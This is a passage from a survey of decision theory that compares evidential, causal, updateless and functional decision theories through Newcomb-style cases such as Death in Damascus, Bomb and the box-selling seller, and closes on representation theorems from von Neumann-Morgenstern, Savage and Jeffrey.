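| Coin landed tails | Demon predicted "Up" | Demon predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Chooser says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

An evidential decision theorist assumes that the prediction is right, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". The demon can then tell from her answers how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

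Neither answer dominates, so causal decision theorists disagree about which to give. Some follow EDT in such cases, and others permit either answer or let the advice depend on how likely Chooser initially thinks she is to give each one. Gallow's version of CDT adds up the rows and recommends "Up", because 34 + 40 is greater than 22 + 44. A follower of Gallow therefore says "Up" however the coin lands, so the demon learns nothing and has to guess. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

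If the coin lands tails, both Choosers know the same things. Both would have said "Up" on heads, and both know that the demon knew this. So when they choose differently, Ahmed can't attribute the gap between 42 and 127 to a difference in their evidence.

The follower of Gallow comes out ahead only because of heads, where she averages 220 and the evidential decision theorist gets 40, although both say "Up". On tails, the evidential decision theorist does better, with 44 against 34. The follower of Gallow gets more on heads because the demon knows that she would also have said "Up" on tails. An evidential decision theorist could reasonably call that a better opportunity, which is also how two-boxers explain why one-boxers are rich.

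Weatherson doesn't offer the case as a refutation of EDT. If we replace the payoff of 400 with anything between 0 and 60, EDT's followers again do better on average, but the advice of both theories stays the same. That payoff isn't possible on tails, which is where the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that comparing averages shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, which is a strange way to judge theories on which people should consider only what can still happen.

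### Paying for better news

Eva pays her fee to prevent a later choice she expects to regret. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which John, an evidential decision theorist, pays even though he has no such choice to prevent. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails or let him go if it landed heads. First they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. Each time, the light is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 90% likely to be green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. He is certain that he always does the same thing when he sees red.

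John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, his credence is lower, because paying is evidence that he would also have paid in an earlier round, so this red light may be one he bought. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate a credence of about 0.867 for a version in which the lights also differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after losing one's memory. Since John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, he should pay according to EDT.

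But payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers. They just see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company to send you false migraine warnings so that the true ones worry you less.

The case has advantages over Newcomb Coin Toss as an argument against EDT. It needs no predictor, and John has no later choice that it would help him to commit to in advance. The memory loss isn't essential, because Isaacs and Levinstein can tell the same story about twins who are both sure they will make the same choices. They also say the argument works even if John isn't certain that he always does the same thing. They concede that EDT might escape the argument if it allowed only choices that still look best once you know you are going to make them, but they doubt this is a good restriction.

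### Tossing a coin against Death

Causal decision theorists also end up poorer in some cases. Gibbard and Harper describe a man who knows that Death has predicted whether he will go to Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds another option. For a small fee, the man can let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict how it will land.

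Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation with survival worth 10 and death worth 0. Let q be the man's credence that Death is in Damascus. Then the causal expected values are:

- Going to Aleppo: 10 × q.
- Staying in Damascus: 10 × (1 − q).
- Tossing the coin: 5 minus the fee.

At least one of the first two figures is always 5 or more, so CDT never recommends paying for the coin. But people who choose a city themselves almost always die, while those who toss the coin survive half the time, so EDT recommends paying.

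The two-boxer's usual excuse doesn't work here. Lewis could say that two-boxers never had a chance at the millions, but one of the two cities is always safe, so the man who dies in Aleppo could have survived in Damascus.

Lu defends CDT by questioning the story. He thinks that someone has to explain how Death can foresee any choice of city but not the toss of a coin, and that the coin looks less attractive once we have such an explanation. In a blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz argues instead that CDT doesn't tell the man to pick a city. As soon as he leans towards Damascus, he has reason to think that Death is there, and Aleppo looks better. He can only end up undecided, and something other than reasoning will have to settle where he goes. Whether this is fatal depends on what Death can predict:

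| Death can predict | Undecided person | Person who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

On this account the undecided person does better in two of the four versions. Ahmed's argument depends on the third version, where Death can predict how the man's indecision will end but not how the coin will land. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there, because someone who knows that indecision will kill him would rather do anything else. But CDT doesn't recommend the coin either, because if the man is sure he will toss it, going straight to a city looks just as safe and saves the fee. So no choice is stable, which Schwarz calls "a little awkward". He suggests that CDT may recommend nothing in this version, or that it needs an extra rule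 for picking the best of the unstable options, which would be the coin.

### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

In Newcomb's problem and in Damascus, you meet the predictor through bad luck. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that someone could make to causal decision theorists for profit. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy. You both think her prediction is 75% reliable.

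Whichever box you buy, it has a 25% chance of containing $3, so your average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Under EDT, you should therefore buy nothing.

A causal decision theorist uses her credences about what the seller has already done. She assigns probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ to the seller having predicted that she would buy nothing, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, so it contains money with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, the second box contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These sums add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The causal expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So she buys it, and loses 25 cents on average.

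The seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal decision theorist will still expect to gain at least 5 cents from buying one of them, but will lose about 5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The seller has already made her prediction, and the buyer can't commit herself on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. The buyer knows that she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT tells her to pay the 20 cents. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

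In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz gives the same answer he gave Ahmed. He thinks CDT requires a choice to look best at the moment you make it. Buying either box fails that test, because deciding to buy a box is evidence that it is empty, so a causal decision theorist should stay undecided on Tuesday. If the seller can't foresee how the theorist's indecision will end, the theorist makes a profit on average, does better than EDT's followers and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz thinks CDT may give no stable advice, though buying nothing seems better than buying a box.

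Oesterheld and Conitzer don't think a causal decision theorist can rely on being unpredictable. The seller might know the source code of a buyer that is a computer program, or empty the boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. They also consider a version of CDT for people without precise credences, which judges each option by the least favourable probabilities such people consider reasonable. This version would tell them to buy nothing here and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So this case threatens the rule of maximising causal expected value more than it threatens two-boxing, which is supported by a dominance argument that buying a box lacks.

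Schwarz finds a case from Gallow more puzzling. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects you to end up with, $100 in the next one and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose you took A. If the predictor expected you to keep it, A contains nothing and B contains $100. If it expected you to swap, A contains the debt and B contains nothing. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A and swapping costs only $60, so under CDT you should swap. But if the predictor is infallible, everyone who swaps loses $60 and everyone who doesn't breaks even.

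Here Schwarz falls back on the argument that the two theories' followers have unequal opportunities. The predictor leaves a debt in the first box that a causal decision theorist takes and nothing in the first box that an evidential decision theorist takes, so the causal decision theorists, who swap, started with worse boxes.

### Which comparisons are fair

No theory wins every case:

| Problem | Average for EDT's followers | Average for CDT's followers |
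|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 90% reliable predictor | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| The same with transparent boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Weatherson's signalling game | 42 | 127 (Gallow's version) |
| Two boxes at $1 each | $0 | −$0.25 |
| The same with Monday's offer | $0 | −$0.20 |

No theory's followers could do best in every case. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone could always set up a problem that rewards people simply for using a rival theory. So a low average payoff can count against a theory only if the comparison was fair, and the two sides have different standards of fairness.

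If we compare only people with the same evidence at the moment of choice, EDT's followers should never expect to do worse than people who choose differently. Schwarz is right that this is no achievement, because EDT already chooses by that standard. If we compare only people whose circumstances were the same, two-boxers beat one-boxers by $1,000. But this standard doesn't always favour CDT. Suppose the seller has predicted that the buyer will take the right-hand box, and so has put $3 only in the left-hand one. A causal decision theorist usually takes the right-hand box and loses $1, while an evidential decision theorist buys nothing and keeps her dollar. A causal decision theorist can fairly add that evidential decision theorists usually face two full boxes, since the seller expects them to buy nothing, and that they turn down a certain profit of $2.

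The two cases with an advance payment are harder to dismiss than the others. Eva pays $2,000 and the seller's customer pays 20 cents, each to avoid a choice that her own theory would later recommend. Both can make the same excuses, so anyone who accepts one for Eva should accept it for the customer. The customer can say that she only lacked the power to bind herself, but EDT's followers can't bind themselves either, and they don't lose the 20 cents. She can also use Ahmed's defence of Eva and say that she knew how she would choose on Tuesday, while EDT's followers knew something different about themselves.

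Eva loses money on average but gains $4,000 in half the months, whereas the customer is certain to lose 20 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer also think that a change of mind is easier to justify if something happens in between. Eva would change her mind because she had seen the light, but the customer learns nothing relevant between Monday and Tuesday. On the other hand, the customer can avoid her loss by adopting Schwarz's version of CDT, at least if the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end. Wells's argument, by contrast, applies to anyone who follows EDT at both stages and knows that she will.

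## Whether to judge single choices, policies or decision procedures

Eva and the seller's customer would both be richer if they made decisions differently. Some philosophers conclude that decision theorists should compare ways of making decisions instead of single choices. One-boxing can then be the better option even for people who care only about causes and effects.

### What an experiment should vary

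Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who finds out what a drug does by changing whether patients take it (the independent variable) and controlling for everything else. Greene wants decision theorists to run the same kind of experiment in their heads, and he thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the independent variable should be.

We could judge the single act, as in the experiment that holds Friday's prediction fixed in Joyce's version of the problem. Accepting the thousand-dollar bill then leaves the agent $1,000 richer than refusing it.

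The experimenter could also vary people's decision theories. Before the psychologist makes the prediction, some people get a theory on which they should refuse the bill, and others get one on which they should accept it. The prediction now varies too, because people's theories affect it. If the psychologist is reliable, the first group ends up far richer.

Both experiments measure effects, so someone can favour one-boxing without using evidential expected value. Greene calls the usual debate about two kinds of expected utility "a needless distraction" for anyone who thinks about causes. But his diagnosis doesn't fit every one-boxer. An evidential decision theorist varies the act and lets the prediction vary with it, which is why she takes both boxes once she can see into them. Greene's diagnosis fits people who would take one box even if they could see into both.

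Greene calls theories that come from the second experiment "success-first". On these theories, the rational way of deciding is the one whose users do best under idealised conditions. Greene takes this attitude from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer heads or tails, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Real people mostly say heads and win much more often. Schelling thought a rule that wins more often is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

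### Turning a story into an experiment

Decision problems describe what someone believes, and beliefs can be false. Nozick says only that you have enormous confidence in the Being, which tells us nothing about how much money one-boxers actually get. Greene therefore needs a way to get from a person's beliefs to average payoffs, and he proposes three steps:

1. Describe the person's beliefs in as much detail as the decision requires, including what she thinks causes what.
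2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that when she has a credence of 0.9 in something, it really has a 90% chance of happening.
3. Work out the average result of each act, or of each decision theory, in that situation.

Greene calls the imagined situation an "idealized experimental resolution". He points out that people already rely on one whenever they say one-boxers end up richer.

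Greene also assumes that people in the experiment can think for as long as they need, and he excludes problems in which someone rewards or punishes people for the theory they hold. A demon killing everyone who followed CDT would be no more relevant than somebody poisoning the patients who got the real drug in a flu trial. Newcomb's predictor is acceptable because it responds to the choice it foresees, whatever theory led to that choice.

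He tests the method on the Smoking Lesion, in a version by the philosopher Andy Egan. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smokers get lung cancer more often only because a condition, the lesion, tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she is going to get cancer.

Suppose that 200 people in every 1,000 have the lesion, and that all of them get cancer and nobody else does. Of these 200, 160 smoke, and of the other 800, 40 smoke. Then 80% of smokers get cancer, compared with 5% of non-smokers. If Susan's credences match these figures, not smoking would be very good news, and EDT seems to tell her not to smoke.

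If everyone stops smoking, or adopts a decision theory that forbids it, 200 people still get cancer, because Susan believes that neither her smoking nor her decision theory affects the lesion. The only change is that people lose the pleasure of smoking. So by Greene's method, Susan should smoke, whether he varies acts or decision theories.

This lets success-first theorists both take one box and smoke, a combination that neither of the main theories seems to allow. Evidential decision theorists can reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, Susan can notice whether she has the urge. Once she knows, she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so EDT also permits her to smoke. Greene leaves open whether the defence works.

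When the decision theory is the variable, the method also recommends paying for the coin in Damascus. Greene suspects that no single decision theory does best in every suitable experiment. On his view, the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by the theory that does best in that problem.

Varying the decision theory doesn't always favour one-boxing. If the predictor made its prediction before you were born, no theory you adopt can affect it, so a theory that recommends two-boxing will earn you an extra $1,000. Greene says that an experiment in which one-boxers got rich from such a prediction would test whatever produced those people, not how well they make decisions.

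That is a sensible place to stop, but a two-boxer can ask why Greene doesn't stop sooner. When she is standing in front of the boxes, the theory she held last Friday is as far beyond her control as her genes are. Greene goes back to the theory because he thinks it would be odd if rationality were a handicap. Bad luck and false beliefs can keep people from getting what they want, but he thinks that once we remove those, the people who do best should be the rational ones. A two-boxer, however, thinks that finding an empty box was bad luck too. Greene's experiments make the disagreement much clearer, but they can't show which variable is the right one for judging rationality, and he ends up asserting that it is the decision theory.

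### Theories that put success first

Several philosophers had tried to build a theory of this kind before Greene described the method. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier judged dispositions to choose. He held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that acting on such a disposition is rational. Greene restates this as the rule that if following a plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time, you should carry it out when the time comes.

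The rule doesn't specify the earlier time. The best plan is to take one box if you plan before the prediction, and two if you plan after it. Gauthier later retreated to the view that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made the plan. On this view, you would keep a promise that had benefited you, but you wouldn't carry out a threat that had failed.

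Edward McClennen suggested in 1990 that the relevant time is when you actually make a resolution. Someone who knows that a predictor is coming can resolve to take one box, and should then take only that box. But people in Newcomb's problem usually learn about the predictor only when they see the boxes. They had no earlier chance to make a resolution, so under McClennen's theory they should take both boxes, and most of them get $1,000.

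Meacham avoids this by asking what you would have committed yourself to if you had been able to. Let S be a strategy that settles what to do in every possible decision problem, let w be a way the world could be, and let u(w) be its utility. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy is:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × u(w)

The term ic(w : S) is your initial credence in w on the supposition, evidential or causal, that you follow S. One way to understand initial credences is as the credences you should have if you had no evidence. You do what the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for the problem you face.

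This requires no willpower or earlier promise. Nor do you have to forget what you have learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for people with different current credences. Critics ask why anyone should do what looked reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the critics are assuming the theory he rejects.

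Greene has a different objection, which starts from the fact that Meacham's theory must use the causal supposition to let Susan smoke. If the predictor makes its prediction at noon on 1 July 2017, committing yourself to one-boxing then helps only if it is still earlier than that. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy only if your initial credence that it is earlier than that is greater than about 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone could say what a person with no evidence should believe about the date.

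Functional decision theory (FDT), by Yudkowsky and his fellow AI researcher Nate Soares, does not refer to dates. It treats your way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes a situation as input and gives a choice as output. Under FDT, you choose by asking what would happen if this function gave one output or another. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* explains the idea with a calculator. If you predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your answer and the calculator's both depend on the addition function, although neither causes the other. Similarly, a predictor who works out what you will do is computing your decision function. If that function gave the output "one box", the predictor would have predicted this and put the million in the box.

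MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that FDT combines. One is updatelessness, named after the updateless decision theory Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless person chooses a rule for responding to whatever she might see, without ruling out any possibilities based on what she has actually seen. The other is to count logical dependence, like that between you and the calculator, as a kind of causation.

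A prisoner's dilemma between twins shows the difference. You and an exact copy of you are under arrest. If you both confess, you each get five years, and if you both stay silent, you each get one. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. You can't influence your copy, but you are almost certain to make the same choice. MacDermott and colleagues work out what each theory recommends:

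| | Newcomb's problem | With transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Stay silent |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Confess |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |

Updateless CDT recommends confessing because changing your own rule would not physically affect your copy's rule, whereas FDT recommends staying silent because you and your copy run the same function.

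MacDermott and colleagues also ask how to discover the probabilities that each theory needs. For EDT, you can watch what happens to people like you who make each choice. For CDT, you can assign acts to people at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, you can assign decision rules at random, which is essentially Greene's second experiment. Nobody knows how to run an experiment for FDT, because nobody can make a mathematical function give a different output from the one it gives. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem" and think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute.

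### Approving of two-boxing and wanting to be a one-boxer

A causal decision theorist can accept that one-boxing theories make people richer and still say that two-boxing is correct. "CDT" can refer to a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a decision rational, or to a decision procedure, which is a method someone follows. Let R_CDT be the criterion that a decision is rational only if no alternative has a higher causal expected value. Let P_CDT be the procedure of always doing what R_CDT counts as rational. Philosophers who defend CDT usually mean R_CDT, while AI researchers who complain that it performs badly often mean P_CDT.

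Suppose that Casey learns today that a 90% reliable predictor will scan her brain tomorrow, and that she will face the boxes next week. Before the scan, she can take a pill that will turn her into a committed one-boxer. The pill would affect what the predictor finds, so even by causal standards she can expect $900,000 if she takes it and $101,000 if she doesn't. Under R_CDT, she should take the pill as long as it costs less than $799,000.

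Next week Casey will take one box and leave $1,000 behind. Under R_CDT, that is a mistake, but her earlier choice to become someone who would make it is correct. These are separate choices at different times, so she isn't contradicting herself. An engineer who believes R_CDT could likewise build a machine that takes one box, provided the predictor hasn't examined it yet.

R_CDT is therefore self-effacing, meaning it sometimes implies that people should not use it as their decision procedure. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, can be self-effacing too. Someone who tried to calculate the happiness from every act would waste a lot of time. Other people might also stop trusting her, since she would break a promise whenever she calculated that doing so would produce more happiness. Utilitarianism may therefore imply that she should keep her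 promises without calculating. Most philosophers don't think this refutes utilitarianism, because a claim about which acts are right can be true even if using it to make decisions does harm.

Casey could do the calculation correctly in seconds, so wasted time isn't her problem. Trust is a closer comparison, because in both cases other people foresee how she will choose and treat her accordingly.

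Critics of CDT also dislike the procedure it recommends in place of P_CDT. Suppose Casey can design her own pill and will take it on her twentieth birthday. The best pill by R_CDT's standard would make her take one box if the predictor scans her after that birthday, but two boxes if it scanned her before. The critics find it ugly to treat two equally reliable predictors differently because of a date, and they point out that someone who took one box in both cases would usually end up richer. Casey can reply that the date matters because the pill can affect only later scans. If we judge pills by their effects, hers is the best one by definition. The critics can say that a different pill gets people more money only if they count money that the pill doesn't cause people to get.

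Defenders of FDT deny that they are interested only in procedures, so the dispute is not just a case of philosophers looking for a criterion while AI researchers look for a procedure. They study algorithms to find out what good reasoning is, much as causal decision theorists wrote step-by-step procedures to work out what their theory recommends in the Damascus case. They can also offer their own criterion, R_UDT, on which an act is rational only if it is what you would do under the decision procedure that would bring you the most expected value over your lifetime. R_UDT contradicts R_CDT about what to do when you are already in front of the boxes, so the two criteria are rivals.

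### The box with the bomb

William MacAskill attacks FDT as a criterion in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what situation you are in and what each option will bring you, you should choose the option that brings you the most. You need a theory of expected value only when you are uncertain about something.

His counterexample, Bomb, has two transparent boxes, Left and Right, and you have to take one. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the rest of the set-up. A predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. If it expected you to take Right, it put a bomb in Left; otherwise it left that box empty. It is wrong once in a trillion trillion times.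 You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision function output "Left", it would also have done so when the predictor consulted it, and there would be no bomb. As MacAskill says, you are supposed to take Left even though you know you will burn. You have no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor, so taking Left has no later benefit either.

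Defenders of FDT reply that we should judge the choice by the odds before the prediction was made. If a trillion trillion people would all take Left, the predictor gets one of them wrong on average, and that person burns. The others find Left empty and pay nothing. If they would all take Right instead, nobody burns and almost everyone pays $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding one death is worth more than about $100 trillion trillion. On this view, the person who sees the bomb made a good bet and was very unlucky.

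The defenders also think that anyone who poses a decision problem should explain how people come to face it. A puzzle that begins with the bomb already in view leaves out nearly everything that could have happened to people who would take Left, and for FDT those possibilities are part of the problem.

They also argue against Guaranteed Payoffs with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $100 when you get there. Once you are in town, you know exactly what each option will bring you, and keeping the $100 brings you more. People who obey Guaranteed Payoffs and have no other reason to pay are therefore likely to die in the desert.

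The argument about odds shows that it is better to be the kind of person who takes Left, at least before the predictor looks at you. MacAskill can accept this, because he needs only the judgement that someone who can see the bomb should pay the $100. However rare her situation is, she is still in it. The comparison with the gambler doesn't help much, because a gambler who has lost a good bet can't get her money back, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box. The hitchhiker case is harder to dismiss, because many people feel that he should pay, although some of them may be thinking of gratitude or of a promise he made.

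### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz, who advised a journal against publishing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper without major revisions, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. In one of his examples, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

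He then questions whether FDT's followers do better. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT are ruined. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this when we ask what an engineer should build. But the engineer could instead build an agent that follows CDT and is too proud to give in to blackmail, or one that follows CDT and cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

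Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that dilemma. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. And a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. Schwarz can find a reading on which FDT wins in many fair problems, but that reading seems made to fit FDT. One-boxers and two-boxers likewise could not agree on what it means for a choice to make a difference to someone's winnings.

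In another of his cases, Procreation, FDT's advice seems bad even for the engineer. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having the child, and its followers have much worse lives than CDT's followers.

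A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation reasons identically, since the first father would have had no such reason to have a child. If fathers and children only probably reason alike, the reader added, FDT still makes it more likely that you exist. Schwarz replied that he had meant the probabilistic case, and that he couldn't see how FDT's followers did better in it, even statistically. There may be more of them, but it is strange to count that as a success for someone who already exists and is about to make herself miserable.

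Schwarz's most technical objection is that FDT requires you to suppose something mathematically impossible. If your decision function in fact outputs "one box", it cannot output "two boxes" for the same input. Mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares need a way of supposing the impossible on which only some things follow, and they list this as an open problem. Schwarz wonders why they don't use the ordinary supposition that you are the kind of person who takes two boxes, which isn't impossible.

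That change would remove the impossible supposition without changing FDT's advice about blackmail. How FDT does the calculation won't matter to someone who finds that advice absurd, though anyone who finds it sensible can hope for a better way to calculate it.

### Two principles that no criterion can satisfy

The argument about Bomb relies on a principle that its supporters call "Don't Make Things Worse". Under this principle, a decision that will definitely make things worse can't be rational. R_UDT violates it because it implies that you should burn. R_UDT's defenders answer with another principle, No Self-Effacement. If people shouldn't adopt a decision procedure, then the criterion that the procedure follows can't be correct. R_CDT violates this principle because it implies that Casey should stop following P_CDT.

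No criterion can satisfy both. Suppose that Casey's predictor is infallible and hasn't scanned her yet. She will get $1,000,000 if she takes the pill, but if she doesn't, she will take both boxes and get only $1,000. Turning the pill down would definitely make things worse, so any criterion that satisfies Don't Make Things Worse must recommend taking it. But the pill will make her leave the $1,000 behind next week, which will also definitely make things worse. The criterion therefore recommends that she become someone who violates the principle, so the criterion is self-effacing.

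Defenders of FDT use this against the two-boxer, arguing that if the procedure she recommends makes things worse anyway, CDT has lost the feature that made it attractive. But the principle is about which decisions are rational, and the two-boxer applies it consistently to both of Casey's decisions. Taking the pill is rational because it makes Casey richer, and taking one box next week is irrational because it makes her poorer. The two-boxer has to give up only the hope that a rational person would never want to be irrational, and utilitarians gave up a similar hope without abandoning utilitarianism.

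Neither principle is neutral. In Don't Make Things Worse, "worse" has to mean worse than the other option would have been with the past as it is. Someone who one-boxes for evidential reasons rejects that comparison when she can't see into the box, so the principle adds little to the dominance argument there. It is much more persuasive in Bomb, where evidential decision theorists accept it too.

No Self-Effacement is too strong as it stands. Any criterion would tell people to adopt a different procedure if a demon promised to ruin everyone who followed the one matching that criterion. The principle therefore needs something like Greene's rule against problems that punish people for their theory. Greene allows Newcomb's problem under his rule because the predictor responds only to predicted choices. But a two-boxer can accept this and still deny that a criterion has to recommend itself in such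 a case.

The distinction between criteria and procedures settles part of the dispute. Both sides can agree that, before the predictor looks, it pays to become a one-boxer or to build one. They still disagree about someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. It is too late for her to take a pill, and she should take both boxes according to R_CDT but only one according to R_UDT.

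## What could show that a decision theory is correct

R_CDT and R_UDT imply opposite choices for someone who is already standing in front of the boxes. If she wants to make the correct decision, she needs a way to recognise the correct criterion. She can't identify it by comparing average payoffs, because supporters of the two criteria disagree about which comparisons are fair. Many decision theorists have instead tried to derive a theory from axioms about preference.

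### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem shows that if your preferences obey certain axioms, you choose as if you were maximising an expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the idea with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem, which covers lotteries with known probabilities.

Suppose you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Suppose also that you are indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives you a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and the utility of Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 3/4, because that is the expected utility of the lottery.

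This way of measuring utility works only if your preferences fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used four axioms:

- Completeness: you can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in your ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery never makes the lottery worse.

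They proved that your preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that you always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The axioms can appeal to people who have never thought about averages. For example, someone who breaks Transitivity might prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She would pay to swap one holiday for the next until she had her original holiday again and less money. But the theorem applies only once the probabilities are given, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which probabilities to use.

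### Savage's, Jeffrey's and Joyce's theorems

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 also derives probabilities from preferences. If you would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. In Savage's theory, an option gives you some outcome in each possible state of the world, and you have no control over the states. If you satisfy his axioms, you rank options by expected value, using the same credences in the states for every option.

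Savage's theorem doesn't by itself support CDT, even though causal expected value, like his formula, uses a single set of credences for every option. His formula works with either of Nozick's tables, and the theorem doesn't determine which pair of states to use. With a reliable predictor, the formula favours two-boxing if the states are whether the million is there, and one-boxing if they are whether the prediction is correct.

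Savage's axioms don't settle this either. The one that has received the most attention is the Sure Thing Principle. If two options have the same outcome in some states, your preference between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is. Imagine a variant of Newcomb's problem with these payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | A prize | $0 |
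| Two-boxing | The same prize | $1,000 |

According to the Sure Thing Principle, the size of the prize shouldn't affect your choice. Under CDT it doesn't, and you should take both boxes as long as there is some chance that the predictor expected you to. Under EDT, a larger prize can change the recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing. With a 90% reliable predictor and no prize, V is $0 for one-boxing and $900 for two-boxing. With a prize of $1,000,000, V is $900,000 for one-boxing and $100,900 for two-boxing.

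So anyone who accepts the principle for this table has to reject EDT. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the options, and here they aren't. Causal decision theorists think causal independence is enough. The two sides disagree about the dominance principle for the same reason, so an argument from Savage's axioms is unlikely to convince anyone the dominance argument didn't convince.

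Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory doesn't require the states to be independent of the options. He applied preferences to propositions, including propositions about what you will do. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given that the proposition is true. For the proposition that you take one box, this is V(one-boxing). Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. The theory's most distinctive axiom, Averaging, requires that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" is never better than both or worse than both.

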